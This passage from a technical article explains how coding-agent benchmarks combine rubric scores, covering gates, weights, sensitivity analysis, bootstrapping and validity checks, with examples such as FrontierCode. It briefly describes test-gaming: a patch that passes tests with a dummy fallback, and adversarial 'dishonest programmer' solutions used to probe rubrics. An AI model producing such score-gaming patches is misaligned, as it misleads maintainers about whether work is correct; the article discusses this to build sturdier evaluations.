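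The geometric mean is a bad fit for yes-or-no items because zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so each of these items becomes a gate, whatever its weight. If a rubric had an item worth 0.01 for mentioning the change in the release notes, any patch without that mention would score zero overall. Scoring a failure as a small positive number avoids this, but the overall score then depends heavily on the number chosen. C scores 0.665 if a failed build counts as 0.05, and 0.566 if it counts as 0.01. It is simpler to use the geometric mean only for graded items and to state any gates openly.

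A plain product has no weights. *SWE-Game*, a benchmark of 247 video game tasks by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), uses both weighted sums and plain products. When an agent builds a game or completes an unfinished one, its score is 0.85 times an objective score, which comes mostly from running the game, plus 0.15 times a visual score. When it repairs a broken game, its score is the product of four components: whether the fault is gone, whether the game can still be played through as before, whether other behaviour still works, and whether the submission is valid.

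The repair tasks need a product instead of a sum because the agent starts with a game that mostly works. If an agent submits the broken game unchanged, it gets zero for the repair and full marks for the other three components, so an equally weighted mean would give it 75 out of 100. Multiplying the components gives it zero, and does the same for an agent that removes the fault but breaks all the behaviour it should have preserved. An agent that starts a new game from a written brief has nothing to preserve, so a sum doesn't reward it for doing nothing.

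A product would also have made the construction scores hard to interpret. The best model scored below 60 out of 100 on all three kinds of construction task, and four components of 0.6 multiply to 0.13. Four components of 0.9 give 0.66. Products shrink as components are added, so a score of 0.66 from four components doesn't mean the same as 0.66 from two.

The minimum uses the patch's lowest item score as its overall score, so high scores on other items can't compensate and the weights have no effect. A gets 0.4 for its quality, and raising its scope score from 0.5 to 1.0 would change nothing. This rule makes sense only if the scales are comparable, so that 0.4 on quality is as bad as passing 40% of the tests, and few rubrics can justify that assumption. It also exaggerates judging errors, because a single grade that is too low can set the whole score, while one that is too high usually has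 no effect.

### How FrontierCode's blockers work

The FrontierCode benchmark calls its gates blockers, which Lu and colleagues define as criteria a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it in code review. They include correctness and can also include performance or scope. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the rubric items it meets. Style, type safety and readability are typically not blockers, but whether a patch like C would score zero depends on how that project's maintainer classified the type check.

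Cognition reports a pass rate and a score, and they have a simple relationship. Failed patches add nothing to the total, so averaging over all attempts gives

score = pass rate × average rubric score of the passing patches

If 6 of 10 patches pass and those 6 average 0.90 on the rubric, the score is 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54.

Dividing a model's score by its pass rate gives the average rubric score of its passing patches. In a post on X at the end of June, Cognition (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% on the Extended set, which contains all 150 tasks. Its passing patches therefore averaged about 93% on the rubric. Of the 46.2 points that Sonnet 5 lost, 42.4 came from failed blockers and only 3.8 from everything else. Cognition's *Claude Sonnet 5 is now available in Devin* (2026), from the same day, also puts the model ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 but cautions that coming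 adjustments could change the rankings slightly.

Part of the 93% is also automatic, because a passing patch has met every blocker and gets all of those marks. If blockers held half the weight in a typical rubric, passing patches would have earned about 87% of the remaining marks. If blockers held 80% of the weight, that share would be about 67%. The high average is therefore weak evidence that code that meets the blockers is also well written.

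For this model at least, the gates determined most of the score, and the weights adjusted it only slightly. A model with a lower pass rate could outscore Sonnet 5, but only if their pass rates were close. With a pass rate of 55%, it would need to average about 98% on the rubric. The choice of which items are blockers therefore probably matters much more than the weights of the other items.

(Cognition runs each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reports the best level. If it picked the best level separately for the score and the pass rate, the two figures could come from different runs. In that case, the passing patches behind the score averaged at least 93%.)

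A FrontierCode score can be lower than the pass rate, because a passing patch can earn less than full marks. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led the Diamond set, the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%. Its pass rate was therefore at least 13.4%, and at most 86.6% of its patches failed. If the passing patches averaged 80% on the rubric, the pass rate would be 16.8%. The grading is automated, so maintainers did not review and reject each failed patch.

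### From version 1.1 to version 2.0

FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, has 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
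| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth. The only other change was that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash swapped the last two places. SWE-2 is only 0.4 points behind Muse Wonder, so its exact position means little, but it clearly lost its lead over the middle group. Cognition deserves credit for publishing a comparison in which its own product did worse.

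The gap between the highest and lowest scores also grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points, with most of the growth between the top two models and the rest. Extra gates could produce this pattern. Suppose one model meets each blocker 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, independently of the other blockers. With 10 blockers per task, they pass 60% and 35% of their attempts. With 14, they pass 49% and 23%. The four extra blockers reduce the stronger model's pass rate by about a fifth and the weaker model's by about a third.

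But the tasks changed at the same time. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions modify 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, in codebases that are 25% larger. The tasks also come from more repositories and cover more kinds of work, including security patches. Any of these changes could hurt some models more than others, so we can't tell from the table how much of SWE-2's fall came from the gates. To find out, Cognition would have to score one set of patches with both the old and new blockers. The sudo L7 benchmark makes this comparison easy, because its grader never sees the severity of a criterion. The benchmark stores the verdicts and applies the severities afterwards, so anyone with the verdicts can try other gates without regrading the work.

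Newer models have done better on version 2.0. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, compared with 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon, which was not among Cognition's eight models, scores 41.1% at medium effort. Because a score can't exceed the pass rate, Fable 5.2 must have cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts.

### Averaging over attempts and tasks

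A benchmark has to turn the scores of many patches into one figure for each model. With a plain weighted mean, scoring each patch and then averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging each item over all the patches and then applying the weights. With gates, the two results can be very different.

Suppose patches A, B and C are one model's three attempts at the same task, and the build is a gate. The attempts average 0.9 on correctness, 0.7 on quality, 0.83 on scope and 0.67 on the build.

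| Order of steps | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Gate each patch, then average | (0.775 + 0.875 + 0) / 3 = 0.550 |
| Average the items, then require every patch to build | 0 |
| Average the items, then require most patches to build | 0.817 |

Gating each patch before averaging is right for most purposes, because a project accepts or rejects patches one at a time. If the designer averages first, a single failure either ruins the model's whole score or is hidden by the average. FrontierCode and SWE-Game score each attempt or case before averaging.

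The same problem affects the geometric mean. Averaging the three patches' geometric means gives 0.529, while averaging each item across the patches first and then taking the geometric mean gives 0.811. C's zero for the build makes its geometric mean zero, but averaging the items first turns that zero into 0.67, which lowers the result much less.

A benchmark therefore cannot apply a gate later if it has kept only the average for each item. If A had failed the build instead of C, the four item averages would be the same, but the gated score would be 0.592 instead of 0.550. So a benchmark that might change its gates has to keep every item's result for every patch.

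Averaging scores across tasks also brings back some of the compensation that the gates removed. A gate stops good style from making up for a broken build within one patch, but a success on one task still makes up for a failure on another. Higher quality can also make up for a lower pass rate. A model that passes half of its attempts with perfect marks scores 0.50, and so does a model that passes 62.5% of its attempts and averages 0.80 on those. Someone who has to review every patch would probably prefer the second model if the faults are quick to fix, and the first if they aren't.

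The mix of tasks also affects the average. In FrontierCode's three original sets, Diamond has the 50 hardest tasks, Main adds 50 more, and Extended adds another 50. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, 34.3% and 51.8% on these sets, while Kimi K2.6 scored 3.8%, 16% and 37%. If each model did best at the same level of effort on all three sets, Opus 4.8 must have scored about 55% on the tasks that Main adds and 87% on those that Extended adds, compared with about 28% and 79% for Kimi K2.6. The lead of Opus 4.8 is therefore about 10 points on the hardest third, 27 on the middle third and 8 on the easiest. A benchmark made up mainly of easy or very hard tasks would show a much smaller difference between the two models.

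Tasks can also end up with unequal numbers of attempts, for example when a run crashes. The sudo L7 leaderboard calculates the share of attempts that pass on each task, then averages those shares over the tasks. If a model passes all three attempts at one task and fails its only valid attempt at another, its score is 50%. Pooling the attempts would give 75%, because the task with more valid attempts would carry more weight.

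### What a wrong verdict costs

The main cost of a gate is that one wrong verdict erases everything the patch earned, instead of only that item's weight. The risk grows with the number of gates. This table shows the chance that a flawless patch survives when the judge wrongly fails each gate at a given rate and its errors are independent:

| Wrong failures per gate | 3 gates | 6 gates | 12 gates |
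|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 14% | 64% | 40% | 16% |

Missed faults are less dangerous. A patch with two real faults passes only if the judge misses both, a 1 in 400 chance at an error rate of 5%. A score with many gates is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and it lowers the best models' scores the most because more of their patches deserve to pass.

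In the human check for sudo L7, three candidate graders each agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of the verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. If the grader were wrong in every disagreement, the bottom row of the table would roughly apply, and even a perfect agent would pass only about 40% of its attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 passes 52.2%, so wrong failures on the gates are probably rarer than the disagreement rate suggests, or they cluster in the same attempts. Some of the disagreements must be the engineers' mistakes. Still, grading errors could easily account for a score a few points below 100% on such a leaderboard.

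A designer can reduce the damage by reserving gates for faults that would make a maintainer reject the patch outright and that a script or a very reliable judge can detect. It also helps to test each gate on a valid solution that differs from the reference before using it. Lu and colleagues required the maintainers to write such a solution for each task, and treated the rubric as too rigid if the solution failed.

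The designer can also have a person recheck every patch that failed exactly one gate. A single wrong verdict could have caused each of these failures, and there are usually far fewer of them than failed patches overall. Rechecking only failed patches can only raise scores, so the same person should also recheck some of the patches that passed, because a judge that wrongly fails good work may also wrongly pass bad work.

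## Testing how far the ranking depends on the weights

Patch A came last under one set of weights and first under another, and both sets were defensible. A sensitivity analysis measures how much a ranking depends on the choice of weights. The designer changes only the weights and recomputes the ranking from the same item scores. This takes a computer a few seconds, because nobody has to grade the patches again.

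The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide which weights to test, for example every set in which each criterion has at least 0.10.
2. List sets of weights at even steps across that range. This list is the grid.
3. Compute the totals and the ranking for each set.
4. Count how often the winner changes, and measure how far each new order differs from the original one.

If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible sets of weights for three criteria, 286 for four and 184,756 for eleven. A designer with many criteria can instead group them and vary the weights of the groups, or try a few thousand random sets.

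The fourth step usually uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n systems without ties, Spearman's version is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of squared changes in rank. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that keep their order minus the share that swap.

Neither measure gives extra weight to first place. Swapping the top two of 13 systems lowers Spearman's correlation to 0.995, and so does swapping the bottom two. Most readers care far more about a swap at the top, so the designer should report changes of winner separately.

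On the full grid of 286 sets of weights, patch B wins under 219, patch A under 30 and patch C under 26, and the other 11 end in a tie for first place. C, which fails its type check, wins only when the build has zero weight. If every criterion must have a weight of at least 0.10, 84 sets remain. B wins under 81 of those and A under 2, and one ends in a tie.

B wins under 77% of the weight sets in the full grid. This is not the probability that B is the best patch, because the grid counts a weight set that ignores correctness as heavily as a sensible one. The result therefore means little unless the designer also reports which weights were tested and why.

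### Where two patches swap places

A grid can miss changes that happen between its steps. With a weighted mean, the designer can calculate exactly where two patches swap. If the weights add up to 1 and the patches score a_i and b_i on criterion i, the gap between their totals is

S_A − S_B = sum of w_i (a_i − b_i)

The gap between two patches' weighted scores is linear in the weights, so moving 0.01 of weight from one criterion to another always changes the gap by the same amount. As the weights move in a straight line from one set to another, the two patches can swap ranks at most once, unless they are tied all the way. The point where they swap is called the crossing point.

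Let correctness have the weight f, and split the remaining 1 − f between quality, scope and build in the ratio 5:3:2. At f = 0.50, this gives the original weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The other three criteria then act as one criterion, on which the patches score:

- A: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.55
- B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.95
- C: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.70

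Their correctness scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9, so the totals are:

- A: 1.0f + 0.55(1 − f) = 0.55 + 0.45f
- B: 0.8f + 0.95(1 − f) = 0.95 − 0.15f
- C: 0.9f + 0.70(1 − f) = 0.70 + 0.20f

Setting each pair of totals equal gives the crossing points:

- A passes C when 0.25f = 0.15, so f = 0.60.
- A passes B when 0.60f = 0.40, so f = 0.667.
- C passes B when 0.35f = 0.25, so f = 0.714.

The three crossing points produce four orders:

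| Weight of correctness | Order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | B, C, A | At 0.50: 0.875, 0.800, 0.775 |
| 0.60 to 0.667 | B, A, C | At 0.64: 0.854, 0.838, 0.828 |
| 0.667 to 0.714 | A, B, C | At 0.70: 0.865, 0.845, 0.840 |
| Above 0.714 | A, C, B | At 0.80: 0.910, 0.860, 0.830 |

Testing f in steps of 0.1 would miss the second order, because A and C tie at 0.60 and A already leads at 0.70. The crossing points are also more useful to a reader than a count of ranking changes. Someone who thinks correctness deserves between 0.4 and 0.6 of the total can see from them that B wins.

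The crossing points depend on how the designer splits the rest of the weight. C's score minus B's equals 0.1 times the weight of correctness, minus 0.1 times the weight of quality, minus the weight of the build. If the build kept its weight of 0.10, C could never pass B, because correctness would need a weight of more than 1. C passes B at f = 0.714 only because the build's weight has shrunk to 0.057 by then. A designer who cares about the build should therefore test its weight separately.

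The same method works with gates, provided the gates stay fixed. The designer sets every item of a failed patch to zero and then averages each item over all the patches, which makes a model's score linear in the weights. If a single patch is scored with a geometric mean, the logarithm of the score is linear in the weights, and A overtakes B at a weight of about 0.73 instead of 0.667. Caps make the score nonlinear, so the designer usually has to test a grid of weights. The designer also has to test changes to the gates, since extra blockers may have helped to reorder the models between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0.

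### Pairs that cannot swap

If one system scores higher than another on every criterion, it is said to dominate the other. No set of non-negative weights can then put it behind, because every difference in the formula for the gap is positive. If each system is better at something, a designer can put either one ahead by placing all the weight on a criterion where it scores higher. Comparing the two systems criterion by criterion is therefore enough to show whether their order depends on the weights.

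In *A2Z GameSpec-Bench*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used this shortcut to test their own ranking. Nine coding agents each built 100 games from long design documents. The benchmark scores each game in three ways: a language model inspects the source code, another judges recordings of the game running on fixed inputs, and programs play the game and react to what happens. The total weights the three scores equally.

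Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra take the first three places in that order under every possible weighting. Of the 36 pairs of agents, 30 have a fixed order, and the other six all involve agents ranked fourth to eighth. If every score keeps at least half of its default weight, only two of these pairs can still swap, and no agent moves by more than one place.

One of the two is Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scores 68.4 for its source code against 61.0 for Opus 4.8, but it averages only 49.3 on the two tests that run the game, against 54.6. Under equal weights, Opus 4.8 leads by 56.8 to 55.6. If the source code has the weight s and the other two scores share the rest equally, the agents are tied when

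68.4s + 49.3(1 − s) = 61.0s + 54.6(1 − s)

This gives s = 5.3 / 12.7, or about 0.42, which isn't far above the default of 0.33. With half the weight on source code, GLM-5.3 leads by 58.8 to 57.8.

In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues found that playtests confirmed only 76.8% of the rules that had received full marks from source inspection. Code can look right and still fail when someone plays the game, which is a good reason not to raise the weight on source inspection. A designer who mainly wants working games should give more weight to running them.

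The other pair is GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is better in the recordings, by 56.1 to 51.6, and worse on the other two scores. When the recordings have half the weight, Sol leads by only 60.4 to 60.3, so GPT-5.5 would lead if the recordings had slightly less weight.

*DSAEval* (2026) tests 13 agents on 641 data-science problems. Language models grade each agent's reasoning, code and final result, with default weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The paper also reports the rankings for all 66 combinations of weights in steps of 0.1. Their Spearman correlations with the default ranking ranged from 0.940 to 1.000, with a median of 0.989. The least similar ranking used only the code score and reversed the order of 6 of the 78 pairs of agents.

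Despite these high correlations, the winner sometimes changed with the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won under 60 of the 66 weightings, and MiMo-V2-Pro won under the other six, all of which gave code a weight of at least 0.7. Few designers would weight code that heavily, so even taken at face value, this is only weak evidence against Sonnet's lead.

But the paper's detailed scores contradict the six changes of winner. Both judges put Sonnet 4.5 ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro on all three dimensions. With the judges' scores averaged, as in the main ranking, Sonnet leads by 0.24 points out of 10 on reasoning, 0.24 on code and 0.27 on results, so no weighting can put MiMo-V2-Pro ahead. The default totals match the detailed scores, so the error may be in the sensitivity analysis, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. Until someone resolves it, the six changes are not good evidence that the weights matter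 here.

### Why some rankings hardly move

When criteria are strongly correlated, changing the weights has little effect on the ranking, which is also why equal weights often work well. The three leaders in the game benchmark are an example. Large differences between systems also keep the ranking stable, because a small weakness on one criterion can't outweigh a large lead on the others.

Stability means less if the criterion being varied has an effective weight close to zero, because changing its stated weight then barely affects the order. It also means less if the alternative weights are too similar to the original ones. For example, the ranking of A, B and C stays the same if a designer only moves correctness from 0.50 to 0.45 and 0.55.

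Systems with close scores and opposite strengths are the most likely to swap ranks. Moving an amount m of weight from criterion j to criterion i changes one system's lead over another by m(d_i − d_j), where d_i and d_j are its leads on those criteria. Under the original weights, patch C leads A by only 0.025. C is 0.5 ahead on scope and 1 behind on the build, so each unit of weight moved from scope to build reduces its lead by 1.5, and moving 0.017 erases it. Erasing B's lead of 0.10 over A takes a much larger shift, at least 0.143 from quality or scope to correctness.

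*DSAEval* includes a similar pair of agents. GPT-5.2 ranks third with 7.713 points and MiniMax-M2.7 ranks fourth with 7.699. GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher on reasoning and results, but MiniMax scores 0.21 points higher on code. If the weight of code rises from 0.30 to just over 0.34 and the other two weights keep their ratio, MiniMax moves ahead. The default of 0.30 can't be justified precisely enough to rule out 0.35, so the two agents are better reported as tied.

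Results for single tasks are usually less stable than averages over many tasks. In the game benchmark, the source-code score has its own weights, which can count a rule for more if many other rules depend on it. Lee and colleagues compared equal weights with weights based entirely on these dependencies. Among six of the agents, at least one pair swapped places on 23 of the 100 games. A slightly milder version of the same change did not alter the models' ranking when scores were averaged over all the games. A benchmark that publishes a winner for each task should therefore test the effect of the weights on individual tasks too.

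Dropping criteria is a more severe test, since it sets their weights to zero. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) provides an example from outside programming. Ten AI agents wrote financial research reports, and language models checked whether the reports answered the questions that experts usually address. Most expert reports on a type of topic address the "consensus" questions, while fewer address the "differentiating" questions, which have twice the weight.

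Claude Opus 5.5 won under the default weights and under five alternatives that counted both the consensus and the differentiating questions. When only the consensus questions counted, GLM-5.3 won and 9 of the 45 pairs of agents swapped places. GLM led Claude by 67.4 to 67.1 on the consensus questions, while Claude led by 54.2 to 51.1 on the differentiating ones. If the total were a weighted average of these two scores, GLM would need roughly nine-tenths of the weight to be on the consensus questions to win.

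The choice of questions can also matter more than their number. When Wang and colleagues kept only the questions found in one randomly chosen expert report for each type of topic, the overall winner changed in 24% of 200 trials. Random sets with the same number of questions changed the winner in only 7%. With three expert reports per type, the winner never changed. The designer of a code rubric could run a similar test by building the rubric from one maintainer's items and then from another's.

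### Separating the weights from chance

A ranking can also change because a benchmark happened to include some tasks and not others. The standard way to measure this is the bootstrap, which keeps the weights fixed, randomly draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ranking. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the gaps between systems' scores vary and how often each system wins. Each draw should use the same tasks for every system, because differences in task difficulty would otherwise add noise to the comparison.

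In the financial benchmark, Claude ranked first in 92% of these draws with one judge and 84% with the other. Its lead over GLM with the first judge was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so it isn't certain which of the two is better. On the consensus questions alone, GLM ranked first in 39% of the draws, Doubao in 34% and Claude in 21%. Dropping the other questions thus changes the winner partly by replacing a probable leader with a near tie.

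Claude's 92% of draws indicates how the result might hold up on other tasks of the same kind, while Sonnet's 60 out of 66 weightings indicates how it might hold up if someone valued the criteria differently. More tasks would narrow the uncertainty about a gap, but they can't determine how much quality is worth compared with correctness. Neither analysis can detect a judge's bias against one agent's work.

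*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for reporting both. AI agents rebuilt 1,000 figures from scientific papers as PowerPoint slides. A language model graded each slide out of 100, with 20 points for text, 30 for structure, 15 for layout, 25 for how easily a person could edit the slide, and 10 for visual detail. Each agent made slides both by writing code directly and by using a specialised PowerPoint workflow. The workflow usually made the slides look better but harder to edit, so its value depends on how much weight editability gets.

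The researchers changed that weight and split the remaining points among the other four criteria in their original proportions. This table shows how many points the specialised workflow added for three of the five model-harness combinations. An asterisk means that the 95% interval, found by resampling the figures, includes zero.

| Weight of editability | GPT-5.5 in Codex | MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5.5 in Claude Code |
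|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.97 | +3.29 | +0.89 |
| 10 | +5.45 | +1.99 | −0.35* |
| 25 (default) | +3.16 | +0.04* | −2.21 |
| 40 | +0.88 | −1.91 | −4.07 |

The total is linear in the weights, so Fan and colleagues could also calculate the editability weight at which each effect changes sign. The workflow raises the total for GPT-5.5 in Codex if that weight is below 45.8, and for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code only if it is below 7.2. Both values are far from the default of 25, so most designers would reach the same conclusions. The table doesn't give the values for the other two combinations. They are 0.9 for MiMo-v2.5 and below zero for Claude Opus 4.6, so the workflow lowers both totals under almost any sensible weight.

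For MiniMax-M3, the crossing point is 25.3, almost exactly the default. The workflow improves some criteria for this model but harms editability, and at the default weights the two effects nearly cancel out, so the default result alone would suggest that the workflow makes no difference. Grading more figures might show whether the true effect is slightly above or below zero, but the workflow's value would still depend on the weights.

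Crossing points also have sampling error. At the default weights, the interval for MiniMax-M3 runs from −0.63 to +0.73, and each extra point for editability lowers the effect by about 0.13, so its crossing point could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 31. A designer can get a more exact interval by recalculating the crossing point in every bootstrap draw.

The overall winner in this benchmark depends more on the weights than the conclusions about GPT-5.5 do. The specialised workflow with GPT-5.5 in Codex ranks first in 11 of the 12 weightings tested, but GPT-5.5 writing code directly in Claude Code overtakes it when editability has a weight of 40. Based on the published averages, the two score equally at a weight of about 36. The rank correlation with the default order never drops below 0.95, so the change in first place would not be apparent from the correlation alone.

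Besides the weights and chance, other choices can also change the ranking. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had four AI models take part in psychology experiments through a web browser and scored them on completion, accuracy and how closely their behaviour followed human patterns. The ranking stayed the same under three other sets of weights, and the top model ranked first in all 2,000 bootstrap draws.

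Many sessions ended too early to measure the behaviour properly. Qwen3-VL came last when every session counted, with 26.4 points to GPT-5.4 nano's 36.1, but led by 48.3 to 45.7 when only the measurable sessions counted. The designer of a coding benchmark faces the same choice when an agent crashes or runs out of time. If the benchmark is meant to predict how useful an agent will be, those failures should normally count, but the designer should check how much the ranking depends on them.

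A useful report gives each system's total under the default weights, with its interval, and the share of bootstrap draws that each system wins. For each pair that readers are likely to compare, it also gives the gap and either the nearest crossing point or a note that one system leads on every criterion. If the gap is within the sampling error, the benchmark needs more tasks before it can order that pair. If the gap is clear but a small change in the weights would reverse it, the report should name the criterion responsible so that readers can apply their own priorities.

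## Checking the score against human judgement and against gaming

A ranking can stay the same under every reasonable set of weights and still be wrong, because the items themselves may reward the wrong things. To find out, a designer needs patches that someone has judged in another way, for example by reviewing them or running tests that the rubric doesn't use. A valid score should meet four conditions:

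- Better patches score higher than worse ones for the same task.
- A bad patch can't get a high score, even if its author is trying to get one.
- A good patch doesn't lose marks for solving the problem in an unusual way.
- The score predicts something outside the rubric, such as whether a maintainer would merge the patch.

Agreement between judges isn't enough, because two judges who both reward long comments will agree and both be wrong. Stricter items usually make the second condition easier to meet and the third harder, so the designer has to test both.

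These tests can also settle design choices. Suppose a maintainer who hasn't seen the scores ranks the example patches B, A, C, because C fails its type check. The weighted mean under the original weights ranks them B, C, A, which agrees with the maintainer on two of the three pairs. With the build as a gate, it agrees on all three. Three patches are too few to prove much, but a similar result over a few hundred pairs would be good evidence for the gate. The designer should also count how often a second maintainer agrees with the first, since a score is unlikely to agree with maintainers much more often than they agree with each other.

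### How FrontierCode tests its rubrics

Lu and colleagues describe how Cognition tests each rubric before the task enters FrontierCode:

1. The maintainer who wrote the task explains the reason for every item.
2. The maintainer then acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. Cognition's agent, Devin, looks for more loopholes.
3. The maintainer writes a valid alternative to the reference solution, which also has to pass.
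4. The maintainer writes four different solutions that aim for scores across the range from 0 to 100%.
5. An experienced lead reviews the task over several rounds, followed by a final review with a Cognition researcher. For a random subset of tasks, researchers also solve the task themselves.

Reviewers can send a task back at any stage, and most tasks go through several rounds.

The import command must load a whole file or change nothing. A solution written to game the score might check that the file exists and then load it row by row as before. If that solution passes, the rubric needs a test with a bad row halfway down the file.

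The four solutions in step 4 matter because a weighted score also has to rank working patches. They can reveal that a rubric puts too much weight on its blockers. If blockers carry 95% of the weight, for example, every passing patch gets nearly the same score.

The main weakness is that one person writes the rubric, the attack and the alternative solutions, and may overlook the same thing each time. The reviews help, but a stronger test would be to have a second maintainer write the alternative solutions without seeing the rubric.

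### The claim of 81% fewer errors

Lu and colleagues state their headline result in two different ways. Near the top of their post, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, they say it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. These are different claims because misclassifications also include false negatives.

Suppose an older benchmark wrongly accepts 16 of 100 bad patches (false positives) and wrongly rejects 16 of 100 good ones. If only the false positives fall by 81%, about 3 of them remain, and total errors drop from 32 to 19, or by 41%. If all errors fall by 81%, about 6 remain. A benchmark can also reduce its false positives by rejecting almost everything. A relative figure doesn't show how many errors are left, because a drop from 50% to 9.5% and a drop from 5% to 0.95% are both 81%.

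Cognition made the measurement itself by analysing agents' attempts, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because Cognition doesn't plan to release the tasks. A large improvement is plausible, given the 40 hours of work per task and OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, but the exact number is harder to believe.

In an independent check, maintainers who had no part in the benchmark would review a random sample of patches without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. If they rejected 5 of 100 passing patches, the true rejection rate among passing patches would probably be between 2% and 11%. That is precise enough to tell a good benchmark from a bad one, but not to confirm a figure like 81%.

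### Rubrics that judge patches without running them

Two studies from 2026 compared rubric scores with test results on SWE-bench Verified. In both, one language model explored the repository and wrote weighted yes-or-no items, and another read each patch and marked it against those items without running any code. Neither model saw the hidden tests.

Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores to pick one of 16 attempts at each of the 500 tasks, for two fairly small models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, GPT-5 graded the patches, and the researchers ran the hidden tests on the patch with the highest score. The table shows the share of tasks resolved with each way of choosing:

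| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by a model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a model's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| A perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric closed 63% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice for the first model and 56% for the second. The judge without a rubric closed 50% and 41%, so most of the gain comes from having a capable model read the patches at all. The rubric's lead over that judge is about 4 points, and each result has a standard error of about 2 points. The lead is probably real because it appeared with both models, but it could be much smaller or larger.

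The quality of the rubric writer mattered more. When the much weaker Qwen3-32B wrote the rubrics for Qwen3-Coder's patches, only about 43% of tasks were resolved, not far above the rate for random choice.

The rubrics also caught faults that the tests missed. Saving certain figures in the plotting library Matplotlib caused a crash because one part of the code received no renderer, the object that draws the figure. One patch avoided the crash by returning a dummy zero-size box whenever the renderer was missing. It passed every test but scored low on the rubric. The experiment counts any patch that passes the tests as correct, so the rubric gets no credit for catching a fault like this.

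In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) studied whether such a score can also measure how good a patch is. They scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems whose test results were already public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric per task, and GPT-5.4 marked the items without seeing their weights.

On the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, a randomly chosen passing patch outscored a randomly chosen failing one 82.6% of the time on average, counting ties as half. The scores separated the two groups perfectly on 109 tasks and did no better than chance on 35. Passing patches averaged 0.836 and failing ones 0.513. But 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of the passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one.

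Four cases show why the scores and the tests disagreed:

- A patch for the astronomy library Astropy contained a malformed line that stopped the code from loading. It scored 0.943.
- Four patches for the web framework Django made the same change to a default setting and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.
- In another Django task, the tests required the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentioned. None of the 15 systems passed, but nine patches that handled the reported crash another way scored 1.0.
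- In a third Django task, a patch passed the tests but removed behaviour that the issue hadn't asked to change. It scored 0.083, partly because some other items insisted on the reference solution's method.

The first two are mistakes by the judge. A syntax check would have caught the malformed line, which is a good reason to combine a rubric like this with a few scripts. In the last two, grading with the rubric revealed something that the tests got wrong, although the final score of 0.083 was probably too low.

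Unusual solutions were harder to score. A passing patch had an 87.2% chance of outscoring a failing one when it resembled the reference patch, but only a 76.3% chance when it was written differently. The reference patches averaged 0.814, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5. Some of those 47 may have real faults, but others probably lost marks for not meeting requirements that weren't in the task.

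The choice of rubric also added a lot of noise. When the same judge graded a patch repeatedly with one rubric, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.02. When the researchers generated a new rubric for the same task, scores changed by 0.11 on average. A 0.05 gap between two patches on a single rubric is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Averaging over several rubrics should help, and generating one costs only about $0.25.

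Tests give every failing patch the same result, so Gerek and colleagues also ranked the systems by the scores of their failing patches alone. This ranking nearly matched the ranking by share of tasks resolved, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968. Systems that resolve more tasks also seem to come closer to a correct fix when they fail.

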